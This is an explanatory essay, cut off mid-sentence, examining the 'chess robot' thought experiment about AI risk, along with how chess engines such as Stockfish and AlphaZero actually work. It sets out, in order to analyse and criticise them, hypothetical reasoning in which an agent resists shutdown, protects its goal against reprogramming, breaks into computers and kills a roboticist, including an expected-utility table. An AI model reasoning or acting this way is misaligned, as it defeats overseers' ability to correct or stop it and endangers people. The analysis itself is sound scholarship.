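# Could a chess program improve itself into a world-dominating superintelligence?

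## The story, its sources and the steps it depends on

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the chess-robot story, a thought experiment, to argue that a machine with a harmless goal, winning at chess, could become dangerous without anyone intending it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the story its best-known form in 2008, and the writer James Barrat introduced it to general readers in 2013. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a related argument about a checkers program in 1960.

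In the story, engineers build a program whose only aim is to win chess games. More computing power would help it win, so it breaks into other machines and uses them. It resists being switched off because it could then no longer win. It rewrites its own code to play better, and the new version is also better at rewriting code. After enough rounds of this, it is more capable than humanity at everything, and it takes over the world because people are by then either an obstacle to winning more games or a source of materials it can use to do so.

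This version of the story combines Omohundro's robot and its motives with the idea of accelerating rounds of redesign. That idea comes from a separate line of thought, which the statistician I. J. Good began in 1965 when he described an "intelligence explosion".

### Terms

A chess engine, such as Stockfish or AlphaZero, is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Both are narrow systems, which can perform only the task, or small family of tasks, that their makers built or trained them for. A general system can learn and perform a wide range of unrelated tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it for.

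The usual measure of chess strength is the Elo rating, which predicts how two players will score against each other from the difference between their ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and a player rated D points higher should win, on average, a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points. A lead of 100 gives about 64%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. An engine that gains several hundred rating points has become much better at chess, but the rating does not measure its ability at anything else.

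A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. If the number is the count of chess games won, a future with 900 wins scores 900, whatever happens to anybody in it. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as a chess player might seek money to pay for lessons. Omohundro calls the most common instrumental goals "drives".

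In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own design, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Ordinary learning need not work this way, since a program may get better at checkers by practising without getting better at learning. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "seed AI" for an initial AI able to begin recursive self-improvement.

### Wiener's checkers machine and Samuel's reply

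In December 1959 Wiener lectured in Chicago on the dangers of automation. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Science* published an adapted text of the lecture, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), on 6 May 1960. The paper drew on the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM.

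The simplest game programs of the time gave fixed weights to features of the position, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and played the move with the highest total. The learning machines that Wiener described stopped from time to time to work out, from the record of past games, which weights fitted won games better than lost ones, and then continued with the new weights. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine was markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed it. He conceded that the list of features stayed fixed, and that the machines were clumsy in the endgame because they followed the same strategy at every stage. But because the weights and the resulting play had still gone beyond what the programmer could foresee, Wiener said that the machine had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

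Wiener worried that people would put the checkers program's learning technique to other uses. He did not claim that the program itself would do anything except play checkers. A learning machine might one day control the button in a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would have wiped out humanity. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Wiener expected such harm because learning hides the steps of the machine's reasoning from its designer, and the machine's speed leaves little time to intervene. The designer then cannot foresee "undesired consequences outside the frame of the strategy of the game"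 in time to prevent them.

In both examples a human has connected the machine to the missiles or the bottling line, so the machine never has to get from a game to the outside world by itself. Wiener came closer to the later story in a passage about levels of learning. Engineers had built machines with a fixed policy and were beginning to build machines whose policy improved with experience, and he saw no specific limit to how many such levels they could add. He also thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better.

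Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the abridged text given by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He added that the machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down.

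Wiener had already called it a popular error to think that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in. His evidence was Samuel's own program, which played better than the man who wrote it. But that evidence concerned skill, and the stronger part of Samuel's reply concerned purpose. The checkers program had acquired new weights but no new aim, so both men could be right about it. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions creates a problem for his argument, however. If a machine can derive new aims from the one its programmer specified, the programmer may approve of the original aim and be appalled by what follows from it, without any will or magic being involved. Omohundro's argument, half a century later, is about subsidiary intentions of this kind.

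Neither Samuel nor Wiener changed his position much. Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962). In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said there was a definite danger of computers getting the upper hand if people were not realistic about them, and he attributed that danger to people's "intellectual laziness". The press liked the quarrel. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, reporters presented Wiener as a better-educated successor to Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had predicted that machines would take control of mankind. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

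Two decades later Samuel (1981), in comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. But he conceded that computers had grown so much faster and more complex that they could be expected to enter many fields Wiener had thought closed to them, and he supposed that Wiener would have worried more if he had foreseen this.

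### Omohundro's chess robot

Chess replaced checkers in the story in 2008, when Steve Omohundro opened his paper *The Basic AI Drives* by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He answered that the robot would be dangerous unless it was designed with great care, because it would otherwise resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He attributed these behaviours to the nature of goal-driven systems rather than to explicit programming.

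Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008. An earlier speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied in his own talk that even chess robots could do harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript he published, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal "by taking actions in the world", and says his argument covers "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". His argument about self-modification also assumes that the system can model the future effects of its actions and reason about them. Stockfish does not meet his definition of an intelligent system, because it can only return a chess move.

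Omohundro was not always so careful about the limits of the claim. In the same talk he said that it covered all the systems discussed at the conference, whether their builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. A listener could reasonably have thought he meant programs already running in laboratories. The claim depends on the words "sufficiently powerful", and he did not say how much power is enough or how a chess program would acquire it.

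His later versions make it plainer that the robot is an idealisation. The abstract of *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), a book chapter posted on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, describes the robot as "a simple thought experiment". The chapter makes many of its claims conditional. For example, the robot will want to improve its algorithms if it can get at its source code, and will want to use other computers if it learns that the internet exists. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) specifies "a rational chess robot" whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The term refers to an agent that understands the world and values only winning chess games. It wants money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks. Omohundro wrote that it would behave like a "paranoid human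 sociopath fixated on chess". He described the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, and he proposed to contradict them by building in cooperative goals and surrounding such machines with laws.

That post drew on a journal article, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), in which Omohundro was concerned about autonomous systems that military and economic pressure would lead people to build. Cision's press release was headlined *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, and its text referred to *The Terminator*. The release limited the warning to "future systems", but a reader who saw only the headline would have seen a claim about chess machines themselves.

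Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to one sentence of the form "if your goal is to play good chess, and shutdown means no chess, then you should avoid shutdown". He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, while adults at some of his lectures had stood up red in the face to object. The sentence is a conditional about what an agent with a certain goal has reason to do. It leaves open whether any existing program has such a goal in the relevant sense or knows what shutdown is.

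### Barrat's version

The strangest version of the story, again in Omohundro's words, appears in Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. *Could A Chess Computer Take Over The World?*, an article by Pete on Chess.com, quotes the exchange. Barrat asked how a mild-mannered chess computer could pursue anything beyond the 64 squares of the board. Omohundro asked him to imagine that the robot has just played its best possible game and is about to turn itself off. This is a serious step because it cannot turn itself on again, so it has reason to check whether the game really happened or somebody has tricked it. Unless an instruction forbids it, the robot might put a lot of effort into settling that question before it shuts down, and it might decide that the question is worth "all the resources of humanity".

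Barrat's robot has a different motive from the one in Omohundro's papers. The rational chess robot of 2013 has a goal with no upper limit, because there is always another game to win. Barrat's robot has finished its task and would stop if it could be certain of that. Since no amount of checking brings certainty, even a modest goal can call for unlimited effort. Asking the robot for one good game, instead of as many as possible, might therefore not make it safe.

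It is also the version furthest from any chess program. The robot must have a concept of deception and of itself as something that may or may not be switched on, and it must be able to tell a real game from a convincing imitation. Omohundro said only that it "might" reason this way. Pete judged the scenario far-fetched and "more of a thought experiment than something to worry about", and pointed out that people understood how the engines of the day evaluated positions. Barrat was writing about later machines. In the description of his book printed by the magazine Reactor, AI reaches human-level intelligence first and acquires its survival drives afterwards.

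### Three different machines

"Chess program" can refer to three different machines. The first is the existing chess engine, which receives positions and returns moves. The second is the rational chess robot, an idealised agent whose model of the world includes banks, off switches and roboticists, but whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. The third is the seed AI, which is already a general system and may have been given chess or anything else as its goal.

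Yudkowsky himself distinguished seed AI from game programs. In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras machine learning library, published an essay against the intelligence explosion. He described a seed AI as a system "with general problem-solving abilities slightly surpassing that of humans" that begins to design better AIs. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He agreed that this was more or less what he had meant when he coined the term in 1998, and said that the very fast recent progress of programs at the board game Go had involved nothing he would "remotely consider" a seed AI.

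Yudkowsky did use a Go program as evidence, which is probably one source of the confusion. AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go in three days, without human games to learn from, and had surpassed human knowledge of the game. He saw no strong reason why a general system could not similarly surpass human scientific reasoning. He was arguing by analogy about how fast a machine might learn, not claiming that AlphaGo Zero would start doing science if left running.

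Critics have often directed their objections at existing chess engines. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues, for example, that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space (the set of possibilities the algorithm looks through) for which people defined it. It therefore calls a chess program that pursues its goal by leaving that space "impossible by definition", whatever its computing power.

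This is a strong objection to the fear that Stockfish will one day try to take over the power grid. It is weaker against Omohundro, because he stipulated a robot that chooses among actions in the world, and such a robot's search space includes breaking into a computer. The Utrecht critic anticipated this reply and went on to consider algorithms with a wider search space. But by assuming an agent that understands the world and will do anything in it for the sake of chess, Omohundro puts much of what alarms the reader into his premises. This leaves open why anyone would build such an agent or how an ordinary program could turn into one.

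Chollet also called the AI of his day "hyper specialized", but unlike critics who choose an easier target, he argued mainly against the seed AI. He denied that even a general system could set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. Since these critics wrote, general-purpose language models have appeared, and one that is told to win a game of chess fits none of their descriptions. It is not a chess engine, and its makers did not train it to value only chess.

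### The five steps

For a program built only to play chess to end up ruling the world, five things have to happen.

1. **Acting outside the game.** The program must be able to do something other than make moves, and must have some reason to do it. An engine whose every output is a legal move cannot copy itself or resist an off switch.
2. **Redesigning itself.** It must change the methods by which it plays and learns. Samuel's program adjusted its weights, but the list of features and the procedure for adjusting them stayed as the programmer had left them.
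3. **Becoming general.** Skill at chess must lead to skill at unrelated tasks, such as writing software, earning money and deceiving people. A higher Elo rating would not show that this had begun.
4. **Accelerating.** Each improvement must make the next one easier or larger, by enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Otherwise the process slows down and levels off.
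5. **Overpowering the world.** The system must gain a decisive lead over everybody else, including governments, companies and other AI systems, and must keep it while they react.

The order of the steps can vary. A program might become general while redesigning itself, or it might have to be general before it could redesign anything important. The number of steps that still need an argument depends on which machine the story starts with.

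| Starting point | Included in the description | Still to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chess engine | Skill at chess | All five steps |
| Rational chess robot | Knowledge of the world, the ability to act in it, and a motive to improve itself | That it could redesign itself well, that the gains would accelerate, and that it could overpower everyone else |
| Seed AI | General ability and the ability to begin improving its own design | That the gains would accelerate and that it could overpower everyone else |

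The full story needs all five steps, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If each of those probabilities were one half, the full story would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%. That figure is only an illustration. The steps are far from independent, because a system that had become truly general would find it much easier to act outside the game and to work on its own code. A machine could also do harm without completing all five steps. Wiener's missile controller never redesigns itself or becomes general, but it would do harm if its definition of victory were badly chosen and somebody connected it to the missiles.

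## How a chess program chooses moves and learns

A chess engine looks ahead through sequences of moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. It has to evaluate them because it cannot look all the way to the end of the game. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47, and an engine that examined 60 million of them every second would need more than 10^39 seconds to see them all. Stockfish examines tens of millions of positions a second and does little calculation on each, while AlphaZero examines about a thousandth as many and does far more calculation on each.

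### Stockfish

When it is White's turn, Stockfish tries White's legal moves on an internal copy of the board, then Black's possible replies, then White's answers to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function scores each position at the end of these lines, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. The engine then works backwards, taking the highest score available where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move, because Black will choose whatever is worst for White. This procedure, called minimax, gives each of White's possible moves a score, and the engine plays the move with the highest.

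The number of lines grows very fast. If every position has 30 legal moves, three moves by each side lead to 30^6 final positions, or 729 million. Alpha-beta pruning lets the engine skip most of them. Suppose it has already found a move that gives White at least +0.5 whatever Black does. It then tries another move and finds a reply that wins a bishop, which lowers the score to −3. Black may have an even stronger reply, but White already has a better move, so the engine ignores the remaining replies. The final choice is as good as if it had examined everything. An engine that happened to look at the best move first every time would need to score only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions. Move order therefore matters a great deal, and Stockfish uses a shallow search to decide the order for a deeper one.

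*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes many further shortcuts in the 2016 version, some of them less safe than alpha-beta pruning. One assumes that a player always has a move better than passing, which is usually but not always true in chess. The engine also followed captures and checks until the position was quiet before scoring it. It took its opening moves from a prepared book and looked up perfect play in a table once six or fewer pieces remained.

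That version scored a position much as Samuel's checkers program had, with a weighted sum of features that people chose, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, that takes the basic facts of the position and returns a score. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that they trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from searches of moderate depth, so it estimates what a short search would find without running one. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", because a move changes only a few squares and the engine can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again. The network still cut Stockfish's speed from about 100 million positions a second to 50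 million, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), but it makes up for this by judging each position better. Alpha-beta search still chooses the move, and the network's numbers stay the same while Stockfish plays.

### AlphaZero's network and search

AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, uses a method for chess that DeepMind had developed for Go in AlphaGo Zero. It evaluates positions with a much larger neural network, and people supply no chess features.

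The network computes (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, p lists a probability for each move, and v is the predicted result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. Most mark where each type of piece stands now and stood in the preceding seven positions. The rest record repetitions, whose turn it is, castling rights, the number of moves played and the count towards the fifty-move draw rule. The list p has 4,672 entries, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of leaving a square. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.

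The probabilities guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. The program then goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's average value. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, give the rule for "most promising". At each step the simulation takes the move a with the highest Q(a) + U(a), where

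U(a) = c × P(a) × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(a) is the probability the network assigns to the move, N(a) is its visit count, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move with a high P(a) gets a large bonus U at first, but the bonus shrinks as the move is visited more. Further visits then depend mainly on Q(a).

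Take an invented position with three legal moves, and let c be 1. After 16 simulations the figures might look like this:

| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network ranked A first, but the lines that begin with B have scored better, so the next simulation goes through B. Suppose it reaches a new position that the network scores at +0.60 for the player choosing the move. B then has six visits, and its average rises to (5 × 0.30 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.35.

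If the averages stay near those values, 100 simulations give A about 20 visits, B 79 and C 1. In a match, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, B. In training, it picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, so it plays B about 79% of the time and sometimes tries A. This gives it more varied games to learn from.

Averaging also suits a neural network better than minimax does. A large network occasionally makes large errors, and Silver and colleagues point out that minimax carries the biggest of them up to the root of the tree, while averaging tends to cancel them out.

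### How one game changes the network

The program stores three things for every position in a training game: the position itself, the shares of visits from the search (call them π), and the final result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from the search's visit shares. The last term, scaled by a small constant k, discourages extreme values of θ.

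In the example, π is 0.20 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.01 for C. Suppose the network had predicted v = 0.20 and the player went on to win, so z = 1. The first term is then 0.64 and the second about 1.08, so the loss is about 1.72 without the last term. A training step might change the network's move probabilities to 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09 and its prediction to 0.25, which lowers the loss to about 1.51. Real steps are far smaller, and each one averages over 4,096 positions. The next time the program searches a similar position, it will start with more weight on B.

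If the player had lost, the prediction v would have moved down towards −1, but the probability of B would still have risen, because the second term depends on the search and not on the result. A loss makes the program avoid B only indirectly, as the network gradually learns that the positions after B are bad and later searches visit B less.

### From random play to beating Stockfish

At the start of training, the network's numbers are random, so it plays randomly. The search improves on this a little, mainly because some simulations reach the end of a game, where the rules determine the result. The network learns to imitate the search, the next search uses the improved network, and the cycle repeats. In Go, search raised the rating of AlphaGo Zero's fully trained network from 3,055 Elo, when it simply played its most probable move, to 5,185.

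After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, which Silver and colleagues compared to a human beginner's play. After 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory and influence, and after 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Unexpectedly, it mastered "ladders" only late in training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human players learn.

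*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) presents the main results for AlphaZero. The number of chess training games comes from the 2017 preprint.

| Training run | Games of self-play | Time | Match afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
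| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. That speed, often cited as a sign of how fast a machine can learn, depended heavily on the hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network (the preprint gives 64). The program played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second.

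In the match against Stockfish, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero on four TPUs and 44 cores. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Most games were drawn, so AlphaZero scored only 57% of the points, an Elo lead of about 50. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. All of these versions predated Stockfish's neural network, so we can't infer from these results how AlphaZero would do against a current version.

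### What people supply and self-play never changes

DeepMind's researchers settled almost everything before AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, which then needed no human intervention. For the chess version of AlphaZero, they supplied the following:

| Supplied by people | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Rules | Code that works out the position after any move and recognises when a game is over |
| Board encoding | The 119 grids that describe a position |
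| Action space | The 4,672 possible moves |
| Reward | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss; games that run too long count as draws |
| Network design | The type, number and arrangement of layers, matched to the grid of the board |
| Training code | The search procedure, the loss formula, 800 simulations a move, and a schedule for the size of training steps |

Self-play changes only θ, the numbers inside the network. This approach descends from Samuel's adjustable weights, and Silver and colleagues cite his work when describing the long-standing ambition to build programs that learn from first principles. AlphaZero's network forms its own features, while Samuel's program used a fixed list of them. This lets AlphaZero discover much more about chess, but it gives the program no more control over the procedure by which it learns.

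The fixed parts strongly affect how well the program plays. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games. Using a newer kind of layer raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the move probabilities and the predicted result in one network added about 600 more. People made both changes, and the researchers also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings with a separate optimisation program, using a network from a preliminary run. This tuning was automatic, but it was not part of self-play and could vary only the settings they had chosen.

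The same training procedure works for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, which is why DeepMind called it general. But the researchers had to replace the rules and encodings, and they trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

### What the program represents

People supply the network with no chess features. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, investigated what the network's numbers represent. They ran positions from 100,000 human games through the network and recorded the activity in each layer. Then they tested whether a simple linear formula could calculate familiar chess concepts from that activity, such as whether the player is in check or how safe the king is. They repeated the test on copies of the network from different stages of training.

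The network learned many human chess concepts in a sensible order, although it had never seen a human game. Material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to affect the predicted result by about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility mattered only after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those taught to beginners. Before training, the network spread its probability almost evenly over the 20 possible first moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it came to favour the standard openings.

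Chance also affected what the program learned. In the Ruy Lopez opening, human experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of the four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two gave the other reply more than 85%.

Even if a concept can be read from the network with a linear formula, that does not prove the network uses the concept to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only correlations. They could also test only for concepts they had thought of, and much of what they found in the later layers remained unexplained.

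Other researchers have looked for planning within the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, apart from its search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how it does so varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override this look-ahead when it chooses a move. Any planning the network does is limited to future positions on a chessboard.

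Some of AlphaZero's concepts may be new to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues compared lines that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for patterns of network activity that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The learnability test alone removed 97.6% of the candidates. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested the method on known concepts. The patterns the method found held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, but in only 76% for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation.

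They then gave puzzles based on the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one of them from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12. In one puzzle a grandmaster chose a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to weaken his pawns slightly and made a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

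This is good evidence that AlphaZero's knowledge of chess goes beyond what people had written into earlier engines. The evidence that the players learned specific concepts is weaker. There were only four of them, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and, as Schut and colleagues note, the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves.

The study also describes AlphaZero's plans in terms that recall Omohundro's argument. The program's final aim is always the best result, and along the way it pursues instrumental goals, such as winning a certain piece or controlling more of the board. So in a sense a chess engine has instrumental goals that nobody programmed in one by one, but all of them are states of the board.

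None of these studies searched for concepts from outside chess, so they cannot rule them out directly. The program's design gives a better reason to doubt that AlphaZero has any. Nothing in the 119 grids describes the computer, the electricity supply, the people in the room or the internet, so the network gets exactly the same input whether or not an engineer is about to unplug the computer. Other software handles the clock and the hardware, following rules that programmers wrote.

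AlphaZero also represents its opponent only as a source of moves, not as a person who could be tired, deceived or bribed. During the search it uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, and in training it always plays against itself. It trains to find the best move against best play. Schut and colleagues contrast this with human players, who may take advantage of an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time.

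AlphaZero's reward is also narrower than that of Omohundro's rational chess robot. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, so it has a reason to keep itself running. AlphaZero's reward covers only the current game. If somebody switches the computer off halfway through a training game, that game produces no result, not even a loss, from which the network could learn to avoid being switched off.

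## Would a program that plays to win act outside the game?

A program needs both a reason and a means to act outside its game. Omohundro's argument about the rational chess robot concerns the reason. He stated it in words, but it is an expected-utility calculation and is easier to check with invented numbers.

### The chess robot's calculation

Suppose the robot plays 2,000 games a year against good players, wins half of them and expects to run for ten more years. Its utility function counts only chess wins, so it values that future at 10,000. A roboticist now comes to unplug it for good. If the robot lets him, it wins no more games. It could guard the plug or do what Omohundro feared and stop the roboticist permanently. Either would take time in which it would otherwise have won 50 games.

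| Action | Chance that the robot keeps running | Future wins if it does | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the roboticist pull the plug | 0 | none | 0 |
| Guard the plug | 0.6 | 9,950 | 5,970 |
| Stop the roboticist permanently | 0.9 | 9,950 | 8,955 |

The robot stops the roboticist. As Omohundro points out, its utility function gives no negative weight to murder, so his death matters only through its effect on future games. If the designers had subtracted 20,000 for any attempt to kill, that action would have scored −11,045. The robot would still have resisted, by guarding the plug instead, because the penalty covers only attempts to kill.

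The exact figures matter little, since even a 1% chance of saving the plug is worth about 100 wins, while giving way is worth none if the robot expects to stay off. But an agent like this will cooperate as long as it expects cooperation to bring more chess. If it thinks the roboticist only wants to replace a fan and is 95% likely to switch it on again, giving way is worth about 9,500 wins, more than any form of resistance in the table.

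The same reasoning applies to computing power. Suppose a second computer would raise the robot's share of wins from 50% to 60%, or from 10,000 to 12,000 wins over ten years, but the robot can get one only by breaking in. If there is a 10% chance that somebody notices and shuts the robot down at once, it can expect 0.9 × 12,000 = 10,800 wins from breaking in, which is more than the 10,000 it would get otherwise. At a 20% risk it can expect only 9,600, so it leaves the computer alone. The break-even risk is about 17%. Omohundro adds that a system that acquires resources early can use them for longer and keep others from getting them. His list of methods begins with trade and ends with murder, and the robot would choose between the two only by how each affects its expected number of wins.

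Whether a copy is worth making depends on how the designers wrote the utility function. If it counts wins by any copy, a second machine could double the total to 20,000 and would keep playing if somebody destroyed the first. If it counts only the original's wins, a copy is worth no more than any other useful assistant.

The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. Suppose the roboticist wants to reprogram it to care about checkers as well, so that it splits its time equally between the two games. It would value checkers wins after the change, but it has to judge the change with its current utility function, by which it loses 5,000 chess wins and gains nothing. So it resists, unless it would otherwise be scrapped, since 5,000 wins are better than none. Omohundro gives similar cases. A defeated military system would accept a new goal that kept part of the old one if the alternative was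 destruction, and a very poor system might take money to promote somebody's products. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro mentioned a stranger exception, in which a system might add a desire for revenge to its own utility function and show that function to its rivals to deter them.

Omohundro allowed that some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, do not lead to the drives, but he thought such goals hardly matter for real systems.

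### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation applies only to a robot whose model of the world includes the plug and the roboticist. The robot must use this model to compare plans and be able to carry out the plan it chooses. It must also value games it has not yet started.

Suppose the robot had AlphaZero's reward, which covers only the current game, and an interrupted game counted as 0, the same as a draw. While winning, it would have a reason to guard the plug, but only until the game ended. While losing, with an expected result of, say, −0.6, it would do better if someone pulled the plug, and it might try to arrange that. A lasting motive for self-protection requires a goal that extends over many future games, not just the current one.

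If the robot understands the world but can output only chess moves, it can do little to act on its motives. It could still choose moves for their effect on the people watching, for example by playing beautifully if that made them less likely to stop the game. Without a model of the world, it could not do even this, because nothing in the program would connect its moves with being unplugged. AlphaZero's input describes only the game, so it has no model of the world, and it also has no means of acting outside the game.

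Omohundro gave a reason to expect ordinary programs to come to resemble his robot. He cited a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited if it does not act as if it maximised expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro argued that a system that studied its own design would find such faults and remove them until it behaved like a rational economic agent.

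Making a program's preferences consistent doesn't determine what they are about. An engine that ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss has no circular preferences to remove, and its ranking doesn't include electricity. Greater consistency would not give it preferences about anything outside chess.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore criticised the idea of the maximiser itself. He argued that scenarios like Omohundro's assume one kind of design, a logical reasoner that takes its goal statement literally and maximises a utility number. Nobody had built a general system that way, and the roughly seven billion intelligences that did exist, people, worked differently. He described human thinking as the joint effect of many weak constraints. He also considered the imagined machine incoherent, because it would be intelligent enough to know that its reasoning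 can go wrong, yet would treat its conclusions as beyond doubt even while its programmers told it that they had made a mistake.

Loosemore's charge of incoherence works best against a machine that misreads a human wish, like the nanny of his title, which makes people happy by putting them on dopamine drips. Omohundro's chess robot makes no such mistake. It can recognise that it is fallible, predict that its designers would be horrified, and still choose the future with more chess in it. Loosemore's point about design is harder to answer. If the general systems people build are not single-minded maximisers, the calculation describes none of them exactly, and we can find out how closely they match it only by observing them.

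### A mathematical version

A person who plays a much stronger chess program cannot predict its next move, but can predict who will win. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wanted to make this second kind of prediction about powerful agents in general. A "convergent" instrumental goal is one that helps with a wide range of final goals, such as getting money.

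Their imaginary universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent takes an action in each region, and the actions open to it depend on the resources that it has allocated there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum,

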